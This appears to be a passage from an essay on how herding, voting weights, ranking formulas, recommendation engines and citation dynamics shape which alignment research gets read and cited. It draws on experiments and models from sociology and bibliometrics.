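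This asymmetry has at least two possible explanations. In MIT News' *How online ratings affect your judgment*, Aral says that people are more sceptical of negative influence and more likely to correct it. Readers may feel that an unfair downvote wrongs someone, whereas an undeserved upvote seems harmless. The asymmetry could also come from higher turnout, because both kinds of random vote made people more likely to vote, and the site's users preferred voting up. Suppose a downvote draws five extra voters, of whom four vote up, as they usually would, and one votes down. Together they add three points to the score, more than offsetting the original downvote. In the same article, Duncan Watts, one of the Music Lab researchers, raised a similar possibility when he asked whether the positive bias was specific to this site.

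If people correct low scores out of fairness, harsh early votes should do little harm on any alignment forum where readers pay attention. If scores recovered because people generally tend to upvote, the recovery would be weaker on a forum whose members downvote freely.

*Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments* (2016) reports experiments on Reddit in which random early upvotes raised the final scores of posts but not of comments, while random downvotes lowered the scores of both. The downvotes may have had a lasting effect because Reddit's rankings use upvotes minus downvotes, so a downvoted comment can move down the page, where readers may not see it and vote it back up.

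Corrective voting is therefore most likely to cancel herding when people still see the item, have their own opinion of it and think its score is too low. It does much less to correct a score that is too high. On a ranked page, an overrated post also takes a place that another post could have had.

The effect of an upvote varied with the subject. Muchnik and colleagues found herding on comments about politics, culture and society, and business, but detected none on economics, IT, general news or the site's "fun" section. Alignment posts probably have more in common with IT and economics than with politics, so this is mildly encouraging. But a small effect is easy to miss when the data are split seven ways, and nobody has explained the pattern. The economist Matthew Jackson asked whether herding depends on how subjective the topic is. If so, there should be fairly little herding in discussions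 of whether a benchmark contains an error, and more in discussions of which research agenda is most promising.

### Random early success

People may vote thoughtlessly because votes are free, and may be more careful with money. In 2014, Van de Rijt, Kang, Restivo and Patil studied several kinds of success by giving some people a lucky start on four real websites. The sociologist Kieran Healy quotes most of the main results in *Success Breeds Success up to a Point* (2014).

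| Website | What the experimenters gave at random | Later success without the gift | Later success with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kickstarter (crowdfunding) | a donation to a new project | 39% attracted another donor | 70% did |
| Epinions (product reviews) | a "very helpful" rating | 11.4 positive ratings | 14.9 |
| Wikipedia | an award to a very productive editor | fewer awards from other editors | more awards |
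| Change.org (petitions) | 12 signatures | 1.74 more signatures | 2.32 |

The gap on Change.org could have been chance. The other three were clear, and they lasted for as long as the researchers kept watching.

More initial support didn't bring proportionally more later support. In a further test on Kickstarter, 32% of projects with no initial donor later attracted one, compared with 74% of projects that started with one donor and 87% of those that started with four. Most of the benefit came from the first donor, and the difference between one and four could be due to chance. On Epinions, reviews that began with four positive ratings later received slightly fewer positive ratings than those that began with one.

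The early donations to Kickstarter projects made other people more willing to give, but van de Rijt's 2019 paper notes that they didn't noticeably change how many projects reached their funding goal. If alignment posts are similar, an early boost might bring comments and upvotes without bringing anyone to work on the idea.

The unclear petition result prompted a replication. For *Success-Breeds-Success in Collective Political Behavior* (2016), van de Rijt, Akin and colleagues posted 400 petitions of their own about taxes and inequality. Each started with 5, 23, 41 or 59 signatures from people who had agreed to sign. None had enough to reach the site's list of popular petitions, so more signatures could make visitors more likely to sign but couldn't make a petition easier to find.

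When people who signed several of the petitions are excluded (one signed 321 of the 400), petitions that started with 5 signatures gained 0.47 more on average, and those that started with 59 gained 0.81. The effect is real but tiny, at roughly one extra signature for every 150 initial ones. This suggests that a signature count alone has little influence when it doesn't affect a petition's visibility. But every petition started with at least five signatures, so the experiment couldn't detect a jump between none and one, where the effect on Kickstarter was largest.

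### From songs and votes to research

None of these experiments had researchers choosing papers, so how much they reveal about alignment depends on which parts of the process are similar.

The time it takes to read a paper probably makes popularity more powerful. People in Music Lab had to play a song before they could download it, but researchers can upvote a paper, cite it or tell a student about it without reading it. Even conscientious readers can try very little of what is available. The older Music Lab participants played about 15% of the songs. Reading the same fraction of Arb Research's 800 links would mean reading 120 of them. Most people won't, so whatever puts a paper among the few they do read will matter a great deal.

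Expertise reduces the influence of other people's choices. Alignment researchers know far more about papers in their own area than teenagers knew about unfamiliar bands, so they are better placed to notice flaws. But their expertise is usually narrow. An interpretability researcher looking at a list of papers on agent foundations may have little to go on except the titles, names and scores. Choosing between agendas often requires researchers to judge work outside their own specialities.

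Delay is a bigger obstacle to correction. A listener knows within minutes whether they like a song, but the value of an alignment method may depend on whether it works on models that don't exist yet. Until then, even careful readers may barely be able to tell the better method from the worse one. If 51% of them favour the better one, instead of the 60% assumed earlier, each reader closes the gap by only 0.02 on average, and a lead of a hundred takes 5,000 readers to close. But in research, unlike in music, a later experiment can make obvious a difference that nobody could see at first, and opinion can then change quickly.

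Influence could be stronger among people who know each other than it was in these experiments, where most participants were reacting to strangers. Van de Rijt and colleagues expect that signatures from friends or acquaintances would have had more effect on their petitions. Alignment is a small field in which many people know each other, and a recommendation from a respected colleague is backed by that person's reputation, unlike a download count.

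The comparison with songs is weakest for whole research agendas. Downloading a song doesn't make it any better for the next listener, but each researcher who joins an agenda can make it easier for the next one to work on. Van de Rijt deliberately leaves such cases out of the argument for self-correction and lists them among the conditions that can keep an inferior choice on top. An agenda that becomes popular by luck may also attract the people who make it good.

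## How do votes decide what is read on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum?

A vote on LessWrong changes both a post's score, called karma, and its place on the front page. It can therefore influence later readers in both of the ways that Music Lab's two displays were meant to separate. The site asks members to upvote what they want to see more of and downvote what they want to see less of, so an upvote doesn't necessarily mean that a post is right or important.

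The Alignment Forum shares LessWrong's user accounts, and every post there also appears on LessWrong. Votes from people with voting rights on the Alignment Forum change a post's score on both sites, while other readers' votes change only its LessWrong score, so the DeepMind team's post on interpretability could have 151 points on one site and 62 on the other.

### What a vote is worth

Some people's votes count for more than others'. A user's own karma is the total karma of their posts and comments, and users with more of it add more points when they vote. They can also cast a strong vote by holding the button down. LessWrong's page on *vote strength* gives the thresholds, including these:

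| Voter's karma | Ordinary vote | Strong vote |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 point | 1 point |
| 100 | 1 | 3 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 6 |
| 10,000 | 2 | 9 |
| 25,000 | 2 | 10 |
| 100,000 | 2 | 13 |
| 500,000 | 2 | 16 |

The points a strong vote carries rise much more slowly than the voter's karma. Someone with 25,000 karma has 25 times as much as someone with 1,000, but their strong vote is worth 10 points instead of 6. That is still enough to cancel the votes of ten newcomers.

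A commenter on the same page recalls that the weights were partly meant to stop waves of new users from swamping the site's culture. That seems a reasonable aim, but the weights also create cumulative advantage among voters, because people whose posts were popular get more say in which posts become popular next. If early members liked a particular agenda, their votes keep their extra weight even after most readers prefer something else.

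The Effective Altruism (EA) Forum runs on the same software as LessWrong and covers charity and animal welfare as well as AI. A commenter on a post there, *Vote power should scale with karma*, asked whether there was any evidence that making vote power rise steeply with karma gives better results. The commenter also pointed out that people can gain influence by using strong votes more often, so someone with 100 karma who strong-votes constantly can move more scores than a veteran who rarely does.

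It is hard to know how common this is. One LessWrong member who checked six weeks of their own votes had strongly upvoted between 5% and 25% of posts, but almost no comments. They said they used their full voting power mainly in community controversies.

Because votes are weighted, a post also has fewer voters than its score suggests. A commenter on *Sort forum posts by*, another EA Forum post, mentions an article with over 500 karma from 250 voters. At that ratio, a score of 151 would come from about 75 voters. It can take hundreds of voters to erase a lucky early lead, and few alignment posts get that many.

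In 2022, LessWrong added a second vote to comments, for agreement, which doesn't affect karma. It lets a reader mark a comment as wrong but worth reading. Posts still have a single score, which combines readers' judgments of whether a post is interesting, correct, useful and well written.

### From karma to a place on the page

Since its relaunch as LessWrong 2.0, the site has ranked recent posts with a formula adapted from Hacker News, a technology news site:

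score = karma / (age + b)^a

Age is the time since publication in hours. A larger *a* makes posts sink faster, and *b* stops brand-new posts from getting enormous scores. The LessWrong team's *Thoughts on developing a frontpage Recommendation algorithm for LW* gives the formula without values for the two constants, so take *a* = 1.15 and *b* = 2 as an illustration. A six-hour-old post with 40 karma then scores

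40 / (6 + 2)^1.15 = 40 / 10.9 ≈ 3.7.

To match it, a 24-hour-old post needs

40 × (26 / 8)^1.15 ≈ 155 karma.

Hacker News penalizes old posts more heavily. According to *How Hacker News ranking really works* (2013), its formula subtracts one from the votes, raises the result to the power 0.8, then divides by (age + 2)^1.8. The 24-hour-old post would need about 554 votes there to match a six-hour-old one with 40. Posts also drop quickly under the gentler formula. With the same illustrative constants, a week-old post needs about 165 karma to rank equally with a new post that has 1.

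The voting weights give established authors a head start because each post begins with its author's strong upvote. A newcomer's post starts with 1 point, while a post by someone with 25,000 karma starts with 10. If nobody else votes on either, the veteran's post takes almost 13 hours to rank as low as the newcomer's did when it was published. This advantage doesn't depend on the quality of the new post, though the veteran may well write better posts on average.

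*Sort forum posts by* argues that a post's early luck could then grow as its popularity attracts more readers, partly because people use karma to work out what everyone else is discussing. The author first thought this effect did little harm in effective altruism, but later told a commenter that people should worry about it more.

Voters also have little time to correct a mistake. The LessWrong team finds that people vote much less on older posts. The member who checked their own votes often bookmarks posts and reads them months later, when the order of the comments usually looks fine and voting seems pointless. In Van de Rijt's experiments, better options overtook worse ones, but this relied on a steady supply of new people making choices. A LessWrong post gets most of its voters within a few days, and if it sinks on the first day, the people who would have raised its score may never see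 it.

### What the moderators decide

Moderators influence attention both before and after people vote. They decide whether a new post goes on the front page, where they want posts that are broadly relevant, not tied to recent events, and written more to explain than to persuade. Other posts stay on the author's personal blog, which most visitors don't see unless they change a setting.

The site also adjusts karma by topic when it ranks posts, and users can raise or lower the weight of any tag for themselves. By default, LessWrong boosts posts about rationality and how the world works, a change the team made when "it seemed like AI content was going to eat everything". This default puts alignment posts at a slight disadvantage on the front page, but it does not balance one alignment agenda against another.

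Moderators also choose about three posts a week to curate. These get a star and a place at the top of the list, and the site emails them to subscribers. In January 2025 the mailing list had more than 30,000 subscribers, and typically over half of them opened the email. Curation may be the biggest boost a LessWrong post can get. Karma still influences curation, since moderators read the same front page as everyone else, but a few people who have read a post can overrule its score.

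### The recommendation engine

LessWrong's ranking formula pushes posts down the page within days, so it is a poor way to find the best posts in an archive that goes back to 2006. In *LW Frontpage Experiments! (aka “Take the wheel, Shoggoth!”)*, the LessWrong team complained that the site was supposed to be timeless but had a ranking system built for news. They thought it very unlikely that the most important posts for a newcomer had all appeared in the past two weeks.

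In 2024 the LessWrong team tried a recommendation engine from an outside company, Recombee, which picks posts for each user from the whole archive. It learns from users' clicks and votes, and from whether they scroll as far as a post's comments.

The team randomly assigned users to get the recommendations or not, and those who got them clicked on posts 20 to 30% more often. But when the developers looked at what people were clicking on, they found that the increase came from recommending the most "clickbait-y" posts on the site, citing as one example a post whose title begins "If you weren't such an idiot".

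The team made two main changes to the recommendation engine. It had kept showing people the same posts from the top of its list, so they made it rotate those posts. They also required half of the recommended posts to be more than a year old, 30% to be between a month and a year old, and 20% to be less than a month old. People clicked less after this, but the team decided the changes were worth it.

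According to *Enriched tab is now the default LW Frontpage experience for logged-in users*, the resulting front page took half its posts from the old formula and half from the engine. Under the quotas, about a quarter of the whole list, or roughly four posts in fifteen, would be more than a year old. At first, visitors without an account still saw only the old ranking.

This test provides the best causal evidence about attention on LessWrong itself. Members of a forum devoted to careful reasoning clicked noticeably more when software picked posts to attract clicks, and the posts it picked were not the ones the site's developers think are good. The test changed which posts people saw but not the posts' scores, so it doesn't show that anyone copied anyone else. We also don't know whether the extra clicks led to more reading.

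The developers' experience with votes gives reason to doubt that karma filters out weak work. Their impression from running the system was that votes were too rare to help the engine avoid clickbait, and that people voted on clickbait at least as much as on other posts. They published no figures for this. The engine also strongly favoured recent posts at first, and the developers guessed that this was because people had been reading and voting on recent posts.

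Personalised recommendations may weaken popularity feedback in one respect, because an early favourite can no longer hold the top place on a single list that everyone sees. But readers also lose the shared reading that comes from seeing much the same list.

In 2025 the LessWrong team released a test version of a scrolling feed that mixes posts with comments and other material. The announcement, *LessWrong Feed [new, now in beta]*, says that the site's existing ways of helping people find things were inadequate. Users can change how much they see from each source, but the feed's designer notes that very few people adjust such settings. A handful of developers therefore choose the mix for most readers. Some early users disliked the feed. One wanted the recommender off by default, and another felt that their brain was "constantly being manipulated".

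### Does karma match later judgement?

Each year, LessWrong members nominate posts that are roughly a year old or older, write reviews of them and then vote, and the site features the winners. The delay gives people time to find out whether an idea was useful. According to *2019 Review*, the process is also meant to reward authors for work that lasts and to make the community's opinion of that work common knowledge.

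In the review of posts from 2019, 88 people voted on 116 posts. The top two, Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* and the introduction to *Risks from Learned Optimization*, were about alignment. Habryka, who leads the LessWrong team, wrote that the results in both that year and the previous one had "little correlation" with karma. He took this as a sign that the review was worthwhile, since people would learn nothing new from a review that merely reproduced the karma ranking.

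He gave no coefficient, and a low correlation could also mean that the review's results were noisy because so few people voted. Random ballots would have produced a correlation with karma close to zero too.

Karma may be good at separating weak posts from decent ones, but weak posts rarely reach the review. Karma varies less among the posts that do, which limits how well it can predict anything.

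The 2024 review shows how selective the process is. Members wrote 4,826 posts that year and nominated 671, or 14%. Only 196 of those received at least one review and a positive total of votes. Suppose that karma and lasting value had a correlation of 0.6 across all the posts. Suppose also that members simply nominated the 14% with the most karma. If both quantities follow a bell curve, karma's standard deviation among the nominated posts is 0.44 of its standard deviation among all posts. Calling the first correlation *r* and this ratio *u*, the correlation among nominated posts is

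ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²) = (0.6 × 0.44) / √(1 − 0.36 + 0.36 × 0.44²) ≈ 0.31.

So the correlation falls by about half even though karma is exactly as informative as before. Real nominations probably lower the correlation further. People sometimes nominate a low-karma post because they especially admire it, so the low-karma posts in the review tend to be unusually good.

Other features of the review raise the correlation. Members are unlikely to nominate posts they never read, and karma affected which posts they read. In 2024 the site also weighted review votes by each person's strong-vote power, so many of the same people had extra influence over both karma and review scores. If a good post sank on its first day, it probably has low karma and no nomination, and the two measures match only because few people read it. The 4,155 posts that nobody nominated in 2024 have no review score, so even a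 precise correlation for that year would leave out the posts that matter most for this question.

*Karma Police* attempted a similar comparison on the EA Forum, where users had given posts between −9 and +9 points in a Decade Review according to how valuable they had been. It compared the ranks of the review's top 150 posts with their ranks by karma, adjusted for the forum's growth. The correlation was 0.47, which the author called a passing grade.

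The method was crude, as the author admits. The karma ranking covered only the top 371 posts, and more than half of the 150 weren't in it. The author gave every missing post a rank of 1,000, so one that had just missed the list counted the same as one that hardly anybody had upvoted. The 0.47 therefore largely reflects whether posts made the list, and it can't sensibly be compared with LessWrong's "little correlation" to judge which forum's voters are better.

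Another EA Forum post, *What is the relationship between impact and EA Forum karma?*, compared the karma of ten prize-winning posts with one researcher's estimates of how much good each had done. With so few posts, even a correlation of 0.6 could easily be due to chance, and including only prize winners again narrows the range of posts compared.

The evidence is thin, then, but my reading of it would be wrong if it treated karma as worthless.

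 It probably separates weak posts from decent ones, and is much less reliable for ranking the good ones.

The vote can rank a post far below where some readers think it belongs. After the 2019 vote, one commenter was sad that *Thoughts on Human Models* ranked so low, because they considered it one of the five or so most important LessWrong posts for AI safety in five years. The post's argument is that AI systems might be safer if they didn't model people, while most plans for safe AI rely on very good models of people. Co-author Scott Garrabrant had been promoting the idea at conferences for years, and guessed that it hadn't caught on because he had no alternative plan to offer. Another researcher replied that the arguments were unconvincing.

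So the low rank may have been deserved. But the commenter, a colleague of Garrabrant's, hadn't written a review, partly because they felt it was improper to give an opinion without detailed arguments and partly because they weren't an alignment researcher. People argued about the post's merits only after the voting had ended.

### Posts that everyone can discuss

People often complain that karma rewards posts for having a large potential audience. *Karma Police* argues that most voters aren't experts on most topics, so the highest scores go to posts that the typical reader can understand and check.

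Suppose a forum has 1,000 readers. All of them can follow a post about whether safety researchers should work at AI companies, and 20% upvote it. Only 60 can follow a proof in agent foundations, and 90% of those upvote it. If each vote is worth one point, the first post gets 200 points and the second gets 54, even though readers who understood the second were far more likely to upvote it. The ranking formula keeps the first post visible for longer.

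Something like this happened on the EA Forum in 2022, when the ten highest-scoring posts were all about the effective altruism community, although community posts received less than a third of all karma. The forum responded by ranking such posts lower. *Karma Police* supports this change but notes that it gives people a reason not to tag their posts "community".

Nobody seems to have measured the same effect among alignment posts. It would probably favour forecasts, strategy and arguments about the field over technical work, and, among technical posts, agendas that already have many followers. Popular agendas would then become more popular, because each new recruit is another voter who can understand the agenda's posts. The Alignment Forum's narrower group of voters should reduce the bias against technical work, but they can't all judge one another's specialities either.

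Defenders of karma reply that it was meant to help people decide what to read, not to measure importance, and that a typical visitor will get more from an accessible post than from an excellent one they can't follow. *Karma Police* acknowledges this argument but says a forum could still do better at showing people posts they will later be glad to have read.

The defence works well enough for someone choosing casual reading, but less well when a newcomer uses karma to choose a research agenda or a funder takes a high score as a sign of good research. Scores also affect what gets written, because some authors will write more opinion posts if a quick opinion about the field earns more karma than a month of technical work.

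### An experiment nobody has run

Dividing a post's karma by its number of readers helps separate approval from visibility. A post with 40 karma from 200 readers has more approval per reader than one with 80 karma from 2,000. In a comment on *Sort forum posts by*, a member of the LessWrong team said that they had tried a similar measure some years earlier but struggled to design a good display for it. Such a measure would not remove social influence from the votes.

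Detecting that influence would take an experiment that assigns votes at random, as Muchnik and colleagues did with comments on a news site. Another commenter on the same post suggested having a bot randomly upvote or downvote new EA Forum posts and comparing their karma later, and submitted the idea to the forum as a feature request. No such experiment on LessWrong, the Alignment Forum or the EA Forum appears to have been published, so nobody knows how much of a typical alignment post's score comes from herding.

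LessWrong would have enough posts for an experiment in which half of them, chosen at random, get an extra upvote. If the standard deviation of scores is one and a half times the average, which is a guess, the experiment would need about 1,130 posts to detect a 25% difference in average score, the size Muchnik and colleagues found. At the 2024 rate, members write that many in about three months. The LessWrong team would have to run the experiment, because an outsider would break the site's rule against voting from fake accounts. The team has already run randomised tests of the site's front page.

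## Do citations follow merit or earlier citations?

A citation takes more effort than an upvote and usually comes from a specialist, so citations might follow merit more closely than karma does. But researchers find many papers through the reference lists of other papers, where the most cited ones appear most often, so a paper could keep gaining citations just because it already has many.

### The Matthew effect and Price's model

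In 1968 the sociologist Robert Merton observed that when two scientists independently make the same discovery, the more famous one tends to get the credit. He called this the Matthew effect, after the verse in the Gospel of Matthew that promises more to those who already have. Fame also brings grants and good students, so a scientist who gets ahead by luck can later produce better work.

In 1976 Derek de Solla Price, a physicist turned historian of science, proposed a mathematical model in which papers that already have many citations tend to gain more. In 1999 Barabási and Albert independently arrived at a similar model in *Emergence of Scaling in Random Networks*, while studying networks such as the web. The idea is now better known by their name for it, preferential attachment. Their own paper's citations also show the effect. *Simon's fundamental rich-get-richer model entails a dominant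 first-mover advantage* (2016) compares it with 692 later papers that have "scale-free networks" in their titles, and reports that it has almost ten times as many citations as the pattern among those papers would predict.

In Price's model, each new paper cites *m* earlier papers in its field, and its chance of choosing a paper with *k* citations is proportional to *k* + *a*. The constant *a* gives new papers a chance of getting their first citation. If *a* is 1, a paper with one citation is twice as likely to get the next one as a paper with none. A larger *a* makes earlier citations matter less.

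When the field has *n* papers, they have about *nm* citations between them, so the values of *k* + *a* add up to *n*(*m* + *a*). The next paper hands out *m* citations, and a paper that already has *k* can expect to gain

m(k + a) / [n(m + a)].

Now take the *i*-th paper in the field and add up its expected gains until the field has *n* papers. The total is approximately

a[(n / i)^(m / (m + a)) − 1].

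The table uses *a* = 1, *m* = 20 and a field of 10,000 papers. For comparison, the last column assumes that authors choose their references completely at random.

| Paper's place in the field | Expected citations, Price's model | Expected citations, random references |
|---|---|---|
| 10th | 719 | 138 |
| 100th | 79 | 92 |
| 1,000th | 8.0 | 46 |
| 2,000th | 3.6 | 32 |
| 5,000th | 0.9 | 14 |

All papers in the model are equally good, yet the 1,000th has about 2.2 times as many citations as the 2,000th. Some of that lead comes from being older, since the 1,000th paper has about 1.4 times as many even when references are random. Preferential attachment accounts for the rest. It also gives the very first papers so many citations that nearly all the others get fewer than they would if references were random.

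Luck also affects how many citations a paper gets. Among papers published around 1,000th in the field, about 11% still have no citations when the field reaches 10,000 papers, while 9% have at least 20.

The same formula gives the overall distribution. A paper can expect more than *k* citations only if it came out early enough, and the share of papers that did is (1 + k/a)^−(1 + a/m). For large *k*, the share with exactly *k* citations is therefore proportional to k^−(2 + a/m). This is a power law with an exponent of 2.05 here, so papers with twice as many citations are about a quarter as common.

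Papers with many citations can attract more even if nobody looks at citation counts. *Local network growth* (Vazquez, 2026) explains that this can happen when people just follow links one step from a random starting point. A paper with 50 citations is in 50 reference lists, so a student who opens a random paper and looks up one of its references is far more likely to land on it than on a paper with one citation. Hiding citation counts would therefore leave much of this feedback in place.

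### How well the model fits real fields

*The first-mover advantage in scientific publication* (Newman, 2008) tested Price's model on 2,407 papers about the theory of networks from 1998 to 2008. The earliest tenth of the papers averaged 101 citations each and the next tenth averaged 26, close to what the model predicts. But Newman built the sample from five early, well-cited papers and the papers that cited them, which guaranteed the early papers some advantage.

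The theory of strange matter, a topic in particle physics, showed a similar early advantage over 24 years, but research on adult neural stem cells showed none. Newman attributes this to the stem cell papers belonging to a larger, older field, where researchers had plenty of other work to cite from the start.

A few late papers did much better than the model predicts. One from 2006 had only 63 citations, but it was more standard deviations above the average for its date than the most cited paper in the sample, which had 2,623. Newman suggests looking for real breakthroughs among papers like this. Comparing papers only with others of about the same date removes much of the first-mover advantage, but not the effect of early luck.

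### Adding fitness and ageing

Price's model leaves no room for one paper to be better than another, and it lets early papers stay ahead forever. Wang, Song and Barabási (2013), in *Quantifying Long-Term Scientific Impact*, made a paper's chance of a new citation proportional to

fitness × citations so far × ageing.

The ageing term eventually declines as a paper's ideas lose their novelty. Fitness stands for how new and important other researchers think the paper is. If λ is a paper's fitness relative to the rest of the literature, its lifetime total is

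30(e^λ − 1),

where 30 is the assumed number of references per paper. A paper with λ = 1 ends up with about 52 citations and one with λ = 2 with about 192. Doubling the fitness nearly quadruples the total, because a fitter paper gets more early citations and these bring in still more. If the model is right, merit and earlier citations multiply each other's effects, and it makes little sense to ask what percentage of a paper's citations comes from each.

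Wang and colleagues fitted the model to the first five years of citations for physics papers from the 1960s. Thirty years after publication, the citation counts of 93.5% of the papers were within the range it had predicted. A version without preferential attachment worked for papers with few citations but failed for those with more.

But fitness in this model isn't the same as merit. The researchers estimate it from citations and describe it as the community's response to a paper, so a mediocre paper from a famous laboratory has high fitness if it gets an enthusiastic reception.

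### Why unequal citations prove little

Processes other than preferential attachment can produce a power law, though *Statistical Laws in Complex Systems* (2024) notes that people often treat the pattern as evidence of preferential attachment. If everyone in a field read everything and cited each paper in proportion to its usefulness, citations would follow a power law whenever usefulness did. *Scale-free identity* (2024) describes another alternative, in which items grow at different rates.

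Following papers over time doesn't settle the question either. According to *Scale-free identity*, most research finds that papers gain new citations roughly in proportion to those they already have. But a useful paper would also keep gaining citations, since whatever attracted the first 50 can attract more. To separate the two explanations, you need something that changes how much attention a paper gets without changing the paper.

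### When the author wins a prize

In *Matthew*, Azoulay, Stuart and Wang (2012) used appointments to the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a prestigious funder of American life scientists, to study how status affects citations. An appointment can't improve papers a scientist has already written, so any extra citations to those papers should come from the scientist's new status.

The researchers paired 3,636 such papers with papers by winners of early-career prizes. Both papers in a pair came out in the same journal and year, and had collected citations at nearly the same rate until the appointment. Afterwards their citation counts stayed almost level on average. The main exception was papers from the year just before the appointment, which gained about 24 extra citations over ten years, compared with an average total of 68 for their matches. That increase would move a paper from the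 72nd percentile to the 81st.

The gain was about twice as large in less prestigious journals, and it was also larger for papers on newer topics and papers that drew on several fields. This suggests that readers rely more on an author's reputation when they find the work hard to judge. Many alignment papers cover new topics, draw on several fields and appear outside prestigious journals, so a well-known name may help them more than it helped the average paper in the study.

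The largest gain, for papers published the year before the appointment, is also the least certain. These papers had hardly any citation history, so it was hard to find truly comparable ones, and HHMI's selectors may have been good at spotting papers that were about to become highly cited. Azoulay and colleagues did check that the extra citations weren't coming mainly from the elite group from which the selectors are drawn.

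### Promoting papers at random

Randomised trials avoid this problem by letting chance decide which papers get promoted. In *Controlled experiment finds no detectable citation bump from Twitter promotion* (Branch, Cȏté and colleagues, 2024), 11 scientists, who averaged about 15,000 followers, each picked a journal. Roughly once a month, a coordinator drew five of the journal's new papers at random, and the scientist tweeted about one of them. In the journals with download data, the tweeted papers got 3.9 times as many downloads as the others on the day of the tweet. Three years later, the tweeted papers had slightly more citations, but the difference could easily have been due to chance.

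Schmidt, Theiler and colleagues followed a neurosurgery trial for 4.5 years and found no citation benefit from social media promotion (*Does social media promotion influence citation counts?*, 2025). The table also includes three earlier trials that Branch and colleagues summarise.

| Field | Papers | Promotion | Citations compared with unpromoted papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life sciences | 550 | one tweet by a well-followed scientist | 7 to 12% higher, could be chance |
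| Neurosurgery | 177 | one tweet by the journal | 23% lower, could be chance |
| Public health | 130 | the journal's blog, Facebook and Twitter | 13% higher, could be chance |
| Cardiology | 694 | Twitter, plus a day of free access | 12% higher, disputed |
| Headache medicine | 48 | press releases, graphics and many websites | 11 to 19% higher, depending on the database |

A sixth trial, in chest surgery, used 13 Twitter accounts and reported a much larger gain. An outside reanalysis found no gain, but the surgeons stand by their result. *The impact of Twitter/X promotion on visibility of research articles* reports another trial, of 162 articles, that found no clear difference after a year.

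Branch et al. and Schmidt et al. both take their results as a sign that citations reflect a paper's value. I am more cautious, because most of the promotion was weak.

The average tweet in the life sciences trial drew about 18 clicks, and the neurosurgery tweets produced no detectable rise in visits to the papers' web pages. A trial that barely changes a paper's readership is a weak test of whether more readers lead to more citations. Branch and colleagues also calculate that they would have needed 330 to 770 tweeted papers, instead of 110, to confirm gains as small as the ones they observed.

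Reaching researchers who might cite a paper probably matters more than reaching a large audience. Much of a popular scientist's Twitter audience will never write a paper, but researchers do read arXiv's daily announcements. Haque and Ginsparg (2009) found that papers listed first in those announcements by accident later had more citations.

A brief burst of attention can also affect who gets hired, which matters more to a research field than a few extra citations. Hindi (2026), in *Can a tweet become a job offer?*, reports an experiment with economists who were looking for academic jobs. Senior economists shared the papers of a randomly chosen half. Those papers got far more views, and the candidates who wrote them received on average one more campus visit and slightly more job offers, though early interviews didn't noticeably increase. Sharing a paper both endorsed it and made it more visible,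 so the experiment doesn't separate those two effects.

### Accounts that share machine learning papers

Machine learning researchers often find new work on X, formerly Twitter. Weissburg, Arora and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, examined AK's and Aran Komatsuzaki's large accounts, which share new papers. They matched each shared paper with another from the same venue and year, on a similar topic and by similarly prominent authors. Papers that AK shared had a median of 24 citations, compared with 14 for their matches. The medians for Komatsuzaki were 31 and 12.

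AK and Komatsuzaki shared half of the papers within a day of their release, so they weren't reacting to citations. Peer reviewers had also given similar scores to the shared papers and their matches in the 939 pairs with available scores. But AK and Komatsuzaki may be good at picking papers that other researchers will use. A paper with a useful dataset could attract both a tweet and hundreds of citations without impressing its reviewers.

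Bagchi, Malmi and Grabowicz (2025) estimate that promotion on X brings a computer science conference paper about 44 extra citations over five years, and a physics journal article about 7. They suggest that word of mouth matters more in computer science. Their estimates don't come from random assignment either, and they are far larger than the effect in the life sciences trial, where tweeted papers averaged 0.6 or 1.4 more citations, depending on the database. Promotion may work better in computer science, but some of the gap probably comes from better papers getting more promotion. AK could test this by sharing a random half of a daily shortlist.

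### Choosing topics for their citations

Researchers who expect more citations on a popular topic may also change what they write. *A theory of citations* (Olszewski, 2018) models this as a choice between two topics. "Partisan" researchers choose the topic on which their paper would be better. "Strategic" researchers choose the one that will bring more citations, which depends on the paper's quality multiplied by the share of later researchers working on that topic.

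In one of Olszewski's examples, half of the researchers are strategic, and two thirds of all researchers would do better work on X. If everyone were partisan, two thirds would write on X, which is the best outcome in the model. But with twice as many people on X, a strategic researcher will write on Y only if their paper on Y would be more than twice as good as their paper on X. Some who are better at Y therefore switch to X, which makes X more popular and gives other strategic researchers a stronger reason to switch. The share on X rises from 67% to 72%, then 74%, and settles at 75%.

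At that point, a strategic researcher stays with Y only if they are more than three times as good at Y as at X, and half of the strategic researchers who are better at Y have moved to X. Citations also become a poor guide to quality across topics. A paper of quality 1 on X gets 0.75 citations per period in the model's units, while a paper of quality 2.5 on Y gets only 0.625.

The crowding in this model isn't herding, because nobody copies anyone or holds a mistaken belief. Everyone may know that the extra papers on X are worse than the ones their authors could have written on Y. Better evidence about the two topics wouldn't reduce the crowding, but rewarding people for something other than raw citation counts might.

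Olszewski also finds that strategic researchers rush into a topic as soon as they expect a breakthrough. If switching topics only slightly lowers the quality of their work, more papers can appear when people first expect the breakthrough than when it happens. A burst of papers on a new alignment method could therefore mean that researchers expect it to attract citations, even though nobody yet knows whether it works.

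The model's implications are most worrying for researchers with general skills. Someone who can train and test language models can move between several alignment agendas fairly easily, while a mathematician working on agent foundations has fewer options. How much this matters depends on how many alignment researchers are strategic, which nobody seems to have measured. Those who care mainly about reducing the risks from AI would behave more like partisans, though they still need jobs, and employers may count citations. In the model, a topic's popularity also adds nothing to the value of working on it. That assumption is doubtful where researchers share code and check each other's results.

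### Citations within alignment research

No published study seems to have tested these models on alignment research. Ordinary citation data would suit such a test poorly, because so much of the work appears as blog posts. *Risks from Learned Optimization* and *What failure looks like* were the top two entries in LessWrong's review of 2019. Citation indexes can count the first, a series of posts that also exists as a paper. The second is a blog post, and indexes built from papers will miss most of the discussion of it.

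The share of citations missing from an index is larger than the share of work published as posts, because an index records a citation only when both the citing and cited works are papers. If 80% of the work on one agenda consists of posts, and posts and papers cite each other freely, only 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the agenda's citations run from one paper to another. If just 20% of the work consists of posts, the figure is 64%. Two agendas with equally active discussions could therefore differ sixteenfold in recorded citations because of where their members publish. A funder who compared them by citation count would favour the agenda whose members write for conferences.

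Whether early alignment papers have a lasting advantage probably depends on the agenda. An agenda with its own vocabulary and few outside sources, such as agent foundations, may resemble the field of network theory that Newman studied, where the first papers had little competition. Work on training models to behave well draws on a large machine learning literature, so its first papers may have had no more of an advantage than those on adult stem cells. A researcher could check this by adding forum posts, which are dated and link to one another, to the citation record.

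## Do reading lists, courses and fellowships send newcomers to the same topics?

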